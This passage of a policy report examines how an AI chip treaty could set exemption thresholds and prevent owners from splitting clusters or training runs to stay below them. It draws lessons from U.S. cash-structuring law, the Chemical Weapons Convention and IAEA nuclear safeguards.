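| 1.5-fold | 16 months | 11 months | After 9 years |
| 1.9-fold | 13 months | 7 months | After 6 years |
| 3-fold | 8 months | Under 3 months | After 3 years |
| 60-fold | 12 days | 5 hours | Within a year |

The slowest rate is Rahman's assumption for a world in which a treaty restricts AI research. The 60-fold rate could hardly last long, but even one year of it would make the exemption useless. The last column accounts for speed but not memory. An RTX 5090 by itself has only enough memory to train a model of about 2 billion parameters, so one card would remain a poor tool for longer than the table suggests.

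The 1.9-fold rate comes from Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The large share from data is a problem for a treaty that restricts research on algorithms, because anyone can copy a public collection of text.

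Many improvements may help large training runs more than small ones, which would partly explain a slow rate at this scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical technique that improves efficiency by 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. If so, rates measured on frontier models overstate what the owner of one exempt cluster gains. But a thousand caches working together could carry out a training run large enough to benefit fully.

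Evidence from OpenAI suggests that progress at the frontier has sped up. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before any later training, for 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

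This does not mean that a fixed exemption now becomes dangerous seven times as fast, because loss falls with more compute as well as better methods, and the owner of 16 chips benefits only from the better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, a reply to METR on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the jump could reflect two years of ordinary research producing results at once, together with increases in scale that OpenAI had failed to make earlier. If so, the fast rate would not continue, but whenever the better methods leaked or other researchers rediscovered them, they would still strengthen exempt clusters.

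Pretraining loss also does not reflect all progress, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A treaty body that tracked only this loss could therefore underestimate what a small cluster can produce.

### The price of lowering the threshold

A treaty can respond to better algorithms by tightening its limits. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower its cap on computation for this reason, and the MIRI draft lets its technical body reduce the site threshold. This works well for a single improvement, but each further reduction is harder. If algorithms improved threefold per year, a threshold of 16 would have to fall to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two. By then it would cover some people with five top-end gaming cards.

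Each reduction in the threshold also applies to chips that were exempt when people bought them. Nobody had to register those chips, so officials would need to find them through old sales records, appeals to owners and perhaps searches of homes. Some owners would break the rules because they had not heard about the change. If drafters expect to lower the threshold later, they should have sellers record small purchases from the start, even though the buyers have nothing to declare.

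*The Closing Window* suggests reducing the number of small owners instead. Governments could limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres. A university, for example, would keep its access to AI chips, and inspectors would have fewer places to check. But the university would depend on a cloud company that could raise its prices, cut off its access or see some of its work. The policy would also not affect chips that small owners already have, so it works best if governments adopt it before they acquire more.

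## Rules against splitting: what financial reporting offers

Any reporting threshold gives people a reason to split what they have into smaller parts. In finance this is called structuring, and American cash-reporting rules have dealt with it for decades. They combine an aggregation rule, which applies the threshold to the sum of separate transactions, with a law that makes deliberate splitting a crime. A chip treaty could borrow both and learn from the problems with the criminal law.

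### The $10,000 report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires American financial institutions to help the government detect financial crime. When a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, the bank must send a currency transaction report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Banks file these reports routinely, whether or not they suspect a crime.

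Banks must also report smaller transactions that look suspicious, with a threshold of $2,000 or $5,000 depending on the circumstances, according to the Office of Senator Kennedy's *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025). A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 every Friday avoids the first kind of report but may well prompt the second. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer that it has filed one.

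The federal aggregation rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, treats several cash transactions as one if the bank knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank. If a bank knows that one person made three $4,000 deposits at different branches on a Tuesday, it must therefore report $12,000. The bank must also establish who the customer is. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, it must record the identity document it relied on and cannot write "known customer" instead.

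This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to prove a motive. But it misses a customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, or $9,000 at each of two banks on the same day.

The $10,000 limit was still in the regulations in August 2026. The U.S. Senate's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), a bill introduced in October 2025, would raise it to $30,000, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. In mid-September 2026 the Treasury was still considering an increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). FinCEN, however, has ordered certain money-services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026). A chip treaty could similarly set a lower site threshold for regions or trades in which smuggling is common.

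Inflation has made the cash limit much stricter, since $10,000 in 1970 bought more than $80,000 does now. But a fixed limit on chips becomes looser as training methods improve.

### A crime of splitting, and its history

Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, in what is now section 5324 of title 31 of the United States Code. The matching regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), covers anyone who acts "for the purpose of evading" the cash reports. The transactions do not have to fall within one day, and they can involve any number of banks. Someone who splits $45,000 among five banks over five weeks to avoid the reports commits the offence, even if the money came from a lawful source.

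In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned a structuring conviction by five votes to four. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and brought $100,000 of it in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment of that size but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. It lent him a limousine and an employee to go round the local banks, where he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different bank. Because the law punished "willful" violations, the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, and not only that he knew about the reports and meant to avoid them.

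Few people know that splitting a deposit is a crime, so the ruling made the offence much harder to prove. Congress removed the requirement later that year. Prosecutors now have to show that the defendant knew about the reporting duty and split the money to evade it.

The amended law was easier to enforce, and the government then used it against many people who were not hiding any other crime. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could seize money on suspicion of structuring and did not have to charge the owner with a crime. In 2012 it took about $63,000 from Randy and Karen Sowers, dairy farmers in Maryland who had been depositing their farmers' market earnings in amounts below $10,000. They got back about half in a settlement and the rest only in 2016.

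In March 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who audits the IRS, published a review of such seizures from 2012 to 2014. In 91% of the 278 cases sampled, people had obtained the money legally. The auditors found that investigators had been encouraged to pursue "quick hits", which they could settle faster than cases against drug dealers or money launderers.

The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing lawful money for structuring except in unusual circumstances, and the Justice Department adopted a similar policy in 2015. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 wrote the IRS's restriction into law. Structuring lawful money is still an offence, but the agency may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner split it to hide another crime. Owners can ask for a prompt court hearing.

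### The same parts in a rule on chips

A rule for chips would first have to define who counts as a holder. Cash reporting rules count a transaction toward the total of the person on whose behalf it is made, so an employee who deposits a shop's takings adds to the shop's total. A chip rule could likewise count chips toward the total of whoever controls them, even if the invoice names someone else. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly counted a company's subsidiaries together with their ultimate parent.

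The one-day window makes little sense for chips, because a deposit happens at one moment, while an owner keeps a chip for years. A rule on holdings can count what someone has on any given date. A rule on sales needs a period, and the American rule for ordinary businesses is a better model than the one for banks. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires a business that receives cash to add up related payments over 12 months and report within 15 days of the payment that takes the total above $10,000. Under a similar rule with a limit of 16 chips, a dealer who sold a laboratory six H100s in each of three months would have to report after the third sale.

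Even a 12-month period for adding up purchases is too short for chips. Someone who bought 16 a year would have 80 after five years without triggering a report, and most would probably still work. Sellers would have to keep a running total for each buyer and subtract chips only when the buyer proved it had sold or destroyed them.

Proof of intent is harder to carry over from financial reporting to chips. An owner who buys only 15 H100s because a 17th would bring inspectors has done what the threshold was meant to allow, but one who wants 60 and puts 15 in each of four rented rooms has evaded it. Each of those rooms looks the same from the outside as the first owner's site. Evidence of a plan might be a single payer behind several buyers, identical orders placed in the same week, or one technician servicing all the sites.

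*Ratzlaf* suggests that splitting should be an offence whether or not the owner knew it was illegal. The seizures are a reason to make the penalty depend on what else the owner did. A university department that split a cluster to avoid paperwork could be told to declare it, while confiscation would be reserved for owners who had also trained or tried to hide a prohibited model.

Waiting for a hearing creates a risk with chips that it doesn't with a bank account, because the chips can keep training. At the 8-bit speed and 50% utilisation, 120 H100s perform about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 days, almost a third of the MIRI draft's ceiling. Inspectors could switch off and seal suspect chips until the hearing, so an innocent owner would lose some time but keep the hardware.

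The last part is the duty to file, which falls on the bank rather than the customer. The bank has little reason to hide the cash and faces penalties if it does. For chips, the duty would fall on dealers, cloud companies and data centre landlords. They would need to check who their customers are, which is a burden even for banks. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to relieve banks of repeated checks on who owns a company each time the company opens an account, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules*. Second-hand sales between private owners would often involve no business that could file a report.

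*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal that would also provide a counterpart to suspicious-activity reports. Cloud companies would count the hours each customer uses AI chips and trigger a warning at fixed fractions of a regulatory limit. The warnings would draw attention to customers who repeatedly stop just short of the limit, and the companies would not have to look at customers' data or code.

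### Ten companies with 12 chips each

Suppose one person owns ten companies in ten towns, each with 12 H100-equivalents and an ordinary internet connection. Each company is below the MIRI draft's site threshold of 16, but together they have 120, seven and a half times the threshold. That hardware would cost $3 million to $3.75 million at 2025 prices.

At the 8-bit speed and 50% utilisation, one of these companies would take 2.7 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. All 120 chips would take 97 days in one hall, or about five months to do the same effective training if spread over ten towns, based on the earlier estimates of how much dispersal reduces training efficiency.

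FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells banks to presume that separately incorporated companies are separate persons, even if they have the same owner. A bank can drop the presumption if it learns in the ordinary course of business that the companies do not operate independently. Signs of this include shared staff at a shared address, one company's account repeatedly paying another's expenses, or company accounts paying the owner's personal bills. From then on, the bank must add the companies' transactions together. In one of FinCEN's examples, two such companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, and the bank reports $11,000.

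The table shows how many H100-equivalents the owner would have to declare under three rules, depending on how the companies operate.

| Rule | Companies run separately | Companies share staff and money | Companies train one model together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster definition in the MIRI draft | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Bank-style rule, companies presumed separate | 0 | 120 | Probably 120 |
| Total for each owner | 120 | 120 | 120 |

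The bank-style rule catches the second case before any training begins, which the MIRI definition does not. But a chip dealer sees only ten orders from ten addresses. Unlike a bank, it can't see one company paying another's bills, so the authority that receives the dealers' reports would also need tax or bank records to apply the same test.

A total for each owner is simpler, and it also catches an owner who carefully keeps the ten companies separate on paper. But it burdens people such as an investor with stakes in ten drug-discovery start-ups that have no dealings with each other. A treaty could reduce that burden by requiring such owners to declare their chips without moving them into monitored facilities. It would still have to define how large a stake makes someone an owner. A person who recruited ten friends to buy the chips would also escape both rules unless someone could show that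 the friends were acting on that person's behalf.

### The clauses in MIRI's draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues does not total chips by owner, but Article V prohibits several forms of splitting and pooling. Paragraph 2 lets owners keep exempt chips outside declared facilities, provided they do not bring them together or network them into a covered chip cluster, rotate them among sites "to defeat monitoring", or use them for prohibited training. Governments must also make reasonable efforts to detect new clusters assembled from exempt chips.

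Paragraph 3 deals with the first 120 days of the treaty, when governments must find all covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It forbids governments from breaking up, concealing or reassigning chips to evade this duty or to stop a set of chips from counting as a covered cluster.

The ban on pooling works like an aggregation rule, since it applies regardless of the owner's intent. The bans on rotation and on breaking up clusters are closer to the crime of structuring, because they depend on the owner's purpose, and the draft does not explain how an inspector would prove it. If a laboratory sends eight of its 20 H100s to a partner university a month before the treaty takes effect, the transfer could be evasion or part of an ordinary research agreement.

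It is also unclear whether paragraph 3 covers chips that were never together. The owner of the ten companies never had a cluster of 120 to break up. One could argue that the 120 chips "would have been classified" as a cluster if the owner had put them in one place, but the text can also be read as covering only clusters that already existed. American cash law avoids this problem by defining structuring to include conducting transactions in any way to evade a report, over any number of days and at any number of banks. A treaty could similarly forbid anyone to acquire, place or hold chips in separate lots in order to stay below the site threshold.

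Paragraph 3 binds governments, not private owners, so each country would need a domestic law to apply it to companies. A separate question is whether a government is in breach when a private owner splits a cluster.

### Compute structuring

Compute structuring is the same tactic applied to computing jobs. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three forms of it. A developer can split a training run into parts that run one after another, each continuing from the partly trained model the last one produced. The developer can also run the parts at the same time under different accounts or at different cloud companies, or disguise training as some other kind of work.

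Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies look for splitting using records they mostly keep already, such as which chips a customer used, for how long and with how much network traffic. A program first picks out the jobs that might be training. It then adds up the computation in a customer's successive jobs, and in simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data, and flags the customer for inspection if the sum is over the legal limit. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would flag a customer who ran four successive training jobs of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because they add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶. A developer can disguise a job by adding fake activity, but this is of limited use because the job must still do the arithmetic that training requires.

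The program also flags customers who compute fast enough to finish training a large model within about three years. Seferis and Fist assume that developers want to finish within 18 months, and they regard a delay to three years or more as "effectively safe" because the rest of the field will have advanced by then. That reasoning suits a race between companies better than a treaty, which is meant to keep the rest of the field from advancing.

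The method also assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that they know who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. These assumptions are plausible for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. To catch split runs under that limit, Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs from about 10²⁴ FLOP upwards, a hundred times lower. With the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same margin would mean examining every job above 10²² FLOP. A job of that size takes 16 H100s about a week, so far more than ten companies could host one.

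There would also be many more false alarms. Seferis and Fist accept some unneeded inspections as a minor drawback because only a few companies can afford frontier training. The IRS seizures show the damage a rule of this kind can do when it reaches thousands of small owners, most of whom have a harmless explanation.

The program examines one customer at a time, so the ten companies in the example would look like ten customers unless the identity checks revealed their owner. Kryś and colleagues write that work on such checks, and on monitoring workloads, is advancing too slowly to deal with the risk. They also doubt that data exchanges between sites will always reveal parallel training. Seferis and Fist expect these exchanges to occur at regular, recognisable intervals, but INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably mask the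 pattern.

According to Ansari, software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to fool it. Researchers have not systematically tested it against deliberate evasion, and it becomes less accurate when training is spread over several providers.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks record every deposit their customers make, and it is hard to spend large amounts of cash without the money eventually passing through a bank. Someone who splits $100,000 into eleven deposits creates eleven records, and FinCEN can match the reports it receives from different banks. By contrast, a chip may appear once in a dealer's sales records and then run for years in a rented room without creating another record, and no authority yet has a list of even those first sales.

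Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to banks, since they see what their customers rent from month to month. But their records omit chips that companies keep on their own premises, as Ansari points out, and nobody adds up the records of different providers. An owner of small caches would not need to rent any chips. Rules against splitting would therefore work best for rented chips and chips sold after a register begins, and worst for chips that were already privately owned.

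The cash rules also rely on a government that wants to catch the people who break them. Under a treaty, the government might be the one splitting its chips among ministries, universities and friendly companies. It would be unlikely to prosecute itself, and it might own the dealers who are supposed to file the reports. Foreign inspectors would need direct access to chipmakers' sales records, preferably those of chipmakers in other countries, so that they could add up the holdings themselves.

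Even a perfect aggregation rule would not limit a country's total of undeclared chips, because it would not add together the chips of 1,000 unrelated owners with 16 H100-equivalents each. Banking law has no limit on the sum of all deposits below $10,000, because a thousand unrelated shopkeepers with $9,000 each pose no greater danger than one does. The total matters for chips because a government could later requisition all 1,000 clusters and connect them.

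## How chemical and nuclear treaties combine site thresholds with national ceilings

Some arms control systems set both thresholds for individual sites and limits on a country's total. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, caps the total amount of nerve agents and similar poisons that a country may hold. Under nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These safeguards cap the amount of material that a country may exempt from inspection.

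### One tonne for a whole country

The Convention bans chemical weapons but allows small quantities of the same chemicals for research, medicine and protection, such as testing gas masks. It sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains the weapons themselves, such as sarin and mustard gas, and some of the ingredients closest to them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI*, a country may hold at most 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time. It may also acquire at most 1 tonne in a year, whether it makes the chemicals, imports them or takes them from old weapon stocks. The yearly limit alone would let a country save up 5 tonnes in five years, while the limit on holdings alone would let it make a tonne, use it up and make another several times a year.

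Within the tonne there are smaller allowances:

- One "single small-scale facility" can produce the chemicals for any permitted purpose. Its reaction vessels may hold at most 100 litres each and 500 litres in all, ignoring those of 5 litres or less, and their production lines may not be set up to run continuously.
- One other facility can make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes.
- Further facilities can each make up to 10 kg a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.
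- Laboratories can each make less than 100 g a year for those same three purposes, and nobody has to declare or inspect them.

The treaty does not limit the number of research facilities or laboratories. A hundred facilities making 10 kg each would reach the national ceiling of 1 tonne, and so would about 10,000 laboratories making just under 100 g each. On paper, the ceiling solves the problem of the thousand caches, because a country whose total exceeds it breaks the treaty even though no laboratory has to report anything.

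Checking a country's total is harder. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives yearly declarations from the larger facilities, and its inspectors check that production at the small-scale facility is within 1 tonne. But these declarations leave out the laboratories' output, so the OPCW could not use them to tell whether the laboratories had pushed a country over the ceiling. This gap is tolerable for chemicals because even 1,000 laboratories could add less than 100 kg a year, a tenth of the ceiling. With AI chips, however, 1,000 exempt caches of 16 H100-equivalents each would total 16,000, enough on their own to exceed a national tolerance of 10,000.

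The laboratory exemption also does not cover protective work, the purpose closest to a military one. A chip treaty could copy this by exempting small clusters in universities and companies but requiring armed forces and intelligence agencies to declare every AI chip they have. Those organizations would otherwise be obvious places for a government to split a large cluster into small, exempt ones.

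One tonne would be of little use to an army, given that states have declared and destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Convention. A terrorist group could do serious harm with far less. The attackers on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people with a few litres of impure sarin. The ceiling therefore limits what states can do in a war, and other measures have to deal with small groups. Negotiators setting a national tolerance for chips would also have to choose which of these threats it should address, since a total that is harmless if thousands of unrelated people own the chips may be dangerous if one group owns them all.

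### Chemicals with ordinary uses

Schedules 2 and 3 have no ceiling on a country's total. Inspection guidance from the UK government (2016) explains that Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no use outside weapons, while Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses. Industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII* has a reporting band for single sites that make over 100,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, 100,000 times the national ceiling for Schedule 1.

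A ceiling on Schedule 3 chemicals low enough to prevent a weapons programme would shut down whole industries, so the drafters instead set thresholds for individual plants, with lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. The amounts in the last two columns are per year.

| Class | Example | Ceiling for the country | State must declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 1 tonne | 100 g for research and medical laboratories, any amount elsewhere | Any declared facility |
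| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | BZ, an incapacitating drug | None | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Rest of Schedule 2A | Amiton, a former pesticide | None | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Arsenic trichloride | None | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | None | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Many pesticides | None | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
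| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents | None | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

For unlisted chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX* requires only a list of sites with rough production figures, not a national total.

Even the plant thresholds leave some doubt about whether to add up production from all the plants at a site. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*, which covers Schedule 2 chemicals, requires a declaration for any site with "one or more" plants that pass the threshold. Suppose a site has three plants that each make 60 kg of amiton. Read literally, the rule does not cover the site, because no plant exceeds 100 kg. But the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) applies the threshold to the site's production, which at 180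 kg exceeds it. The same question arises over whether to count chips in neighbouring rooms together.

The Convention can do without a ceiling on Schedules 2 and 3 partly because these chemicals are at least one production step away from most chemical weapons. Inspectors check the plants for Schedule 1 chemicals and can take samples. A chip treaty has no equally good check on the end product, because the output of a prohibited training run is a file that the owner can copy elsewhere and delete before an inspector arrives.

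Inspectors also visit few of the plants. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals combined, the yearly limit on inspections in a country is three plus 5% of the number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. India's National Authority CWC, which handles the country's declarations, lists 40 Schedule 3 facilities and 602 facilities for unlisted chemicals in 2023. The formula gives 35 inspections, so the maximum of 20 applies. Inspectors can therefore visit about 3% of these facilities in a year. States can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, which does not count towards the maximum.

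### Adding up the plants below the line

Schedules 2 and 3 have no national ceiling, but each country must report national totals for them. For every Schedule 2 chemical, it reports how much the whole country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous year. For Schedule 3, it reports only production, imports and exports.

The treaty text does not specify whether these totals include plants too small to declare. According to the OPCW's *Section B Industrial Declarations* (2008), a handbook for governments, states settled this in October 2002 for everything except Schedule 3 production by agreeing to apply the threshold for one plant to the country's total. If 40 plants each consume 90 kg of a chemical with a threshold of 100 kg, no plant has to be declared, but the government must report that the country consumed 3,600 kg. The totals for imports and exports include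 trade by individuals and dealers as well as manufacturers.

This lets the OPCW estimate how much activity falls below the declaration threshold. If a country reports consuming 8,600 kg of a chemical and its declared plants account for 5,000 kg, then undeclared plants used the other 3,600 kg. A chip treaty would need a similar figure to separate exempt chips from unaccounted ones.

The subtraction works less well for Schedule 3, because those sites report their production only in bands. Ten sites in the lowest band, 30 to 200 tonnes, could together have made anywhere from 300 to 2,000 tonnes. The 2008 handbook notes that states had not yet agreed on how to calculate national production of Schedule 3 chemicals, so one government could include its small plants while another left them out.

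To calculate its national totals, a government has to collect figures from firms that it never declares to the OPCW. In Britain, every organisation that produces, processes, consumes, imports or exports a Schedule 2 chemical must report to the national authority "regardless of the volumes involved", according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025). Producers, importers and exporters of Schedule 3 chemicals must do the same. Failing to return the reporting form without a reasonable excuse is an offence. Firms are also asked to name their British suppliers and customers, which helps the authority find firms it has missed. Returning the form does not by itself make a firm liable to international inspection.

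The British system therefore separates reporting from inspection. Small firms fill in a form once a year, the government sends the OPCW a single national total, and inspectors visit only large sites. The same arrangement could work for laboratories with a few AI chips. It would be more of a burden for people with gaming cards, who far outnumber the users of Schedule 2 chemicals. A government that wanted to hide something could also leave it out of the total, since the government calculates the total itself.

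### Disputes about small and diluted amounts

Some of the longest disagreements have been about chemicals in mixtures. The Convention exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical but left states to agree on what "low" means. In 2000 they settled on 30% or less for Schedules 2B and 3. They did not agree on a limit for Schedule 2A chemicals, which are more dangerous, until December 2009, more than twelve years after the treaty took effect. In July 2025 the OPCW was still asking governments whether they had put the 2009 decision into practice (*Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4*, 2025).

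The concentration limit can matter more than the weight threshold. Suppose a factory produces 1,000 tonnes of waste containing 5% PFIB, a toxic gas in Schedule 2A. The waste contains 50 tonnes of PFIB, which is 500 times the declaration threshold. A country with a 30% concentration limit would not require the factory to declare any of it, but a country with the 1% limit that India's authority lists would, so two countries with identical factories could report very different totals.

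States also had to decide whether to count a chemical that exists only briefly inside a factory's pipes and is never removed. In 2004 they agreed to count it if it is stable enough to isolate. Without this rule, a company could have avoided a declaration by keeping a dangerous ingredient inside a closed process.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not agree on definitions of "import" and "export" until 2008, and those definitions are voluntary. They exclude goods in transit and treat the country that dispatched a shipment as its source, even if the chemicals were made elsewhere. Without a common rule, a shipment from Germany to Kenya through Dubai could appear in three countries' figures or only in one. Server imports raise the same problem, as the mismatch between China's and Malaysia's records showed.

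These disputes suggest that a chip treaty should settle its counting rules before it sets a number. A national tolerance of 10,000 H100-equivalents means little if one country counts chips in transit, broken chips and gaming cards while another does not. The drafters would also need a quicker way to revise the rules. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes that states first changed the Convention's lists of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it took effect, and Nvidia would release about ten generations of AI chips in that time.

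### One bomb's worth, and a cap on exempt material

Nuclear safeguards start from an estimate of how much material is dangerous. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for unavoidable manufacturing losses. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power stations, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material needs much more work before it could be used in a bomb.

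Inspectors do not need to follow every gram of nuclear material, so states can ask for exemptions. Paragraph 37 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for most safeguards agreements, which specialists call INFCIRC/153, requires the IAEA to exempt material at a state's request. The total exempt material in the country may not exceed fixed limits, however many laboratories hold it.

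For plutonium and enriched uranium, the limit is 1 kg in total. The formula gives each material a weight:

- Plutonium counts at its full weight.
- Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight × its enrichment.
- Uranium enriched to less than 20% counts as its weight × 5 × its enrichment squared.

A state could therefore exempt 80 kg of uranium enriched to 5%, since 80 × 5 × 0.05² = 1. The 80 kg contain 4 kg of uranium-235, but each kilogram of uranium-235 counts as only a quarter of a kilogram because it is dilute. The two uranium formulas give the same answer at exactly 20%, so there is no sudden jump for an owner to exploit.

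The table compares the exemptions with a significant quantity. The first three rows share the 1 kg limit, so a state that exempts 1 kg of plutonium cannot exempt any enriched uranium.

| Material | One significant quantity | Most a state can exempt | Share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 kg | 12.5% |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1.1 kg, containing 1 kg of uranium-235 | 4% |
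| Uranium enriched to 5% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 80 kg, containing 4 kg of uranium-235 | 5% |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 100% |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 100% |

The limit in paragraph 37 is strict for material that is close to usable in a bomb and looser for material that would first have to go through a large industrial plant. It is closer to a national tolerance than the Convention's 1-tonne ceiling is, because it covers only what inspectors do not routinely check, while the ceiling covers everything in the country, including what the government has declared. A country can have hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and uranium as long as everything above the paragraph 37 limit is under safeguards.

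Paragraph 38 removes the exemption if the owner processes or stores the material together with safeguarded material. The MIRI draft similarly withdraws the exemption from small sets of chips if their owners combine them into a larger cluster.

Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol, which requires them to report the quantities, uses and locations of nuclear material exempted from safeguards under paragraph 37. The IAEA introduced the protocol in 1997 to help it find hidden nuclear programmes. These reports let the IAEA add up the exempt material even though inspectors do not routinely visit it.

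Paragraph 36 adds exemptions with no limit on the national total, for example for gram quantities of nuclear material in measuring instruments and for plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238, an isotope so hot that it is impractical for bombs. These exempt a class of product, as a chip treaty might exempt gaming cards. They are safe without a cap because the physics of the material will not change, whereas gaming cards become faster with every generation.

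### Countries that are exempt as a whole

Many countries have almost no nuclear material. Since 1974 the IAEA has offered them a small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures. To qualify under the original form, a state had to hold less material than the limits in paragraph 37 and keep none in a nuclear facility.

The original protocol made it hard to check whether a state still qualified. The state had to report imports and exports each year and notify the IAEA before putting nuclear material in a facility. But it did not have to submit an initial inventory or admit inspectors. The IAEA accepted that the state had very little material without being able to verify this.

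In September 2005 the IAEA's board recognised this as a weakness and approved a revised protocol. Under it, states must submit an initial inventory, accept inspectors and give early notice of any plans for a nuclear facility. A state loses eligibility for the protocol as soon as it decides to build one.

The board could not impose the revised protocol on states that already had the original, since each had to agree to the change. On 30 June 2020, almost 15 years later, 63 states had the revised protocol and 31 still had the original, according to 核物質管理センター (2022), Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center. In September 2022 the IAEA's General Conference again appealed to the states that still had the original, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

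A chip treaty might offer similar relief to countries with very few AI chips, so that inspectors could focus on the large holders. The nuclear experience suggests that such a country should at least submit an initial inventory and let inspectors check it. The exemption should also expire after a few years unless the parties renew it, so that correcting a mistake does not require every exempt government's consent. A country with few chips today could import thousands within months, or become a convenient place for others to keep theirs.

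### A bomb's worth taken from several places

Suppose a state takes 1 kg of plutonium from each of eight facilities. It has enough for a bomb, but each facility has lost only an eighth of a significant quantity. Under criteria the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995, inspectors aimed to establish, for each facility, that nobody had diverted a significant quantity or more during an accounting period, so all eight facilities could pass.

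After inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear activities in the early 1990s, the IAEA moved towards assessing each state as a whole. Its analysts now work out the routes by which a particular state could acquire one significant quantity of nuclear material, whichever facilities it comes from. They then choose inspections that give a required chance of detecting each route. By the end of 2018, the IAEA had prepared inspection plans of this kind for 130 states, which held 97% of the relevant material, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019).

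Two rules in INFCIRC/153 help inspectors add up small losses across sites. The IAEA keeps one inventory of all safeguarded nuclear material in a country, and it can combine the accounts of several sites into one. In the IAEA's zone approach, inspectors treat all material of one type, in all or part of a country, as a single group. This also helps against borrowing, in which a state moves material from one facility to another to cover a shortage during an inspection. If inspectors check both facilities at the same time, the borrowed material can be in only one of them.

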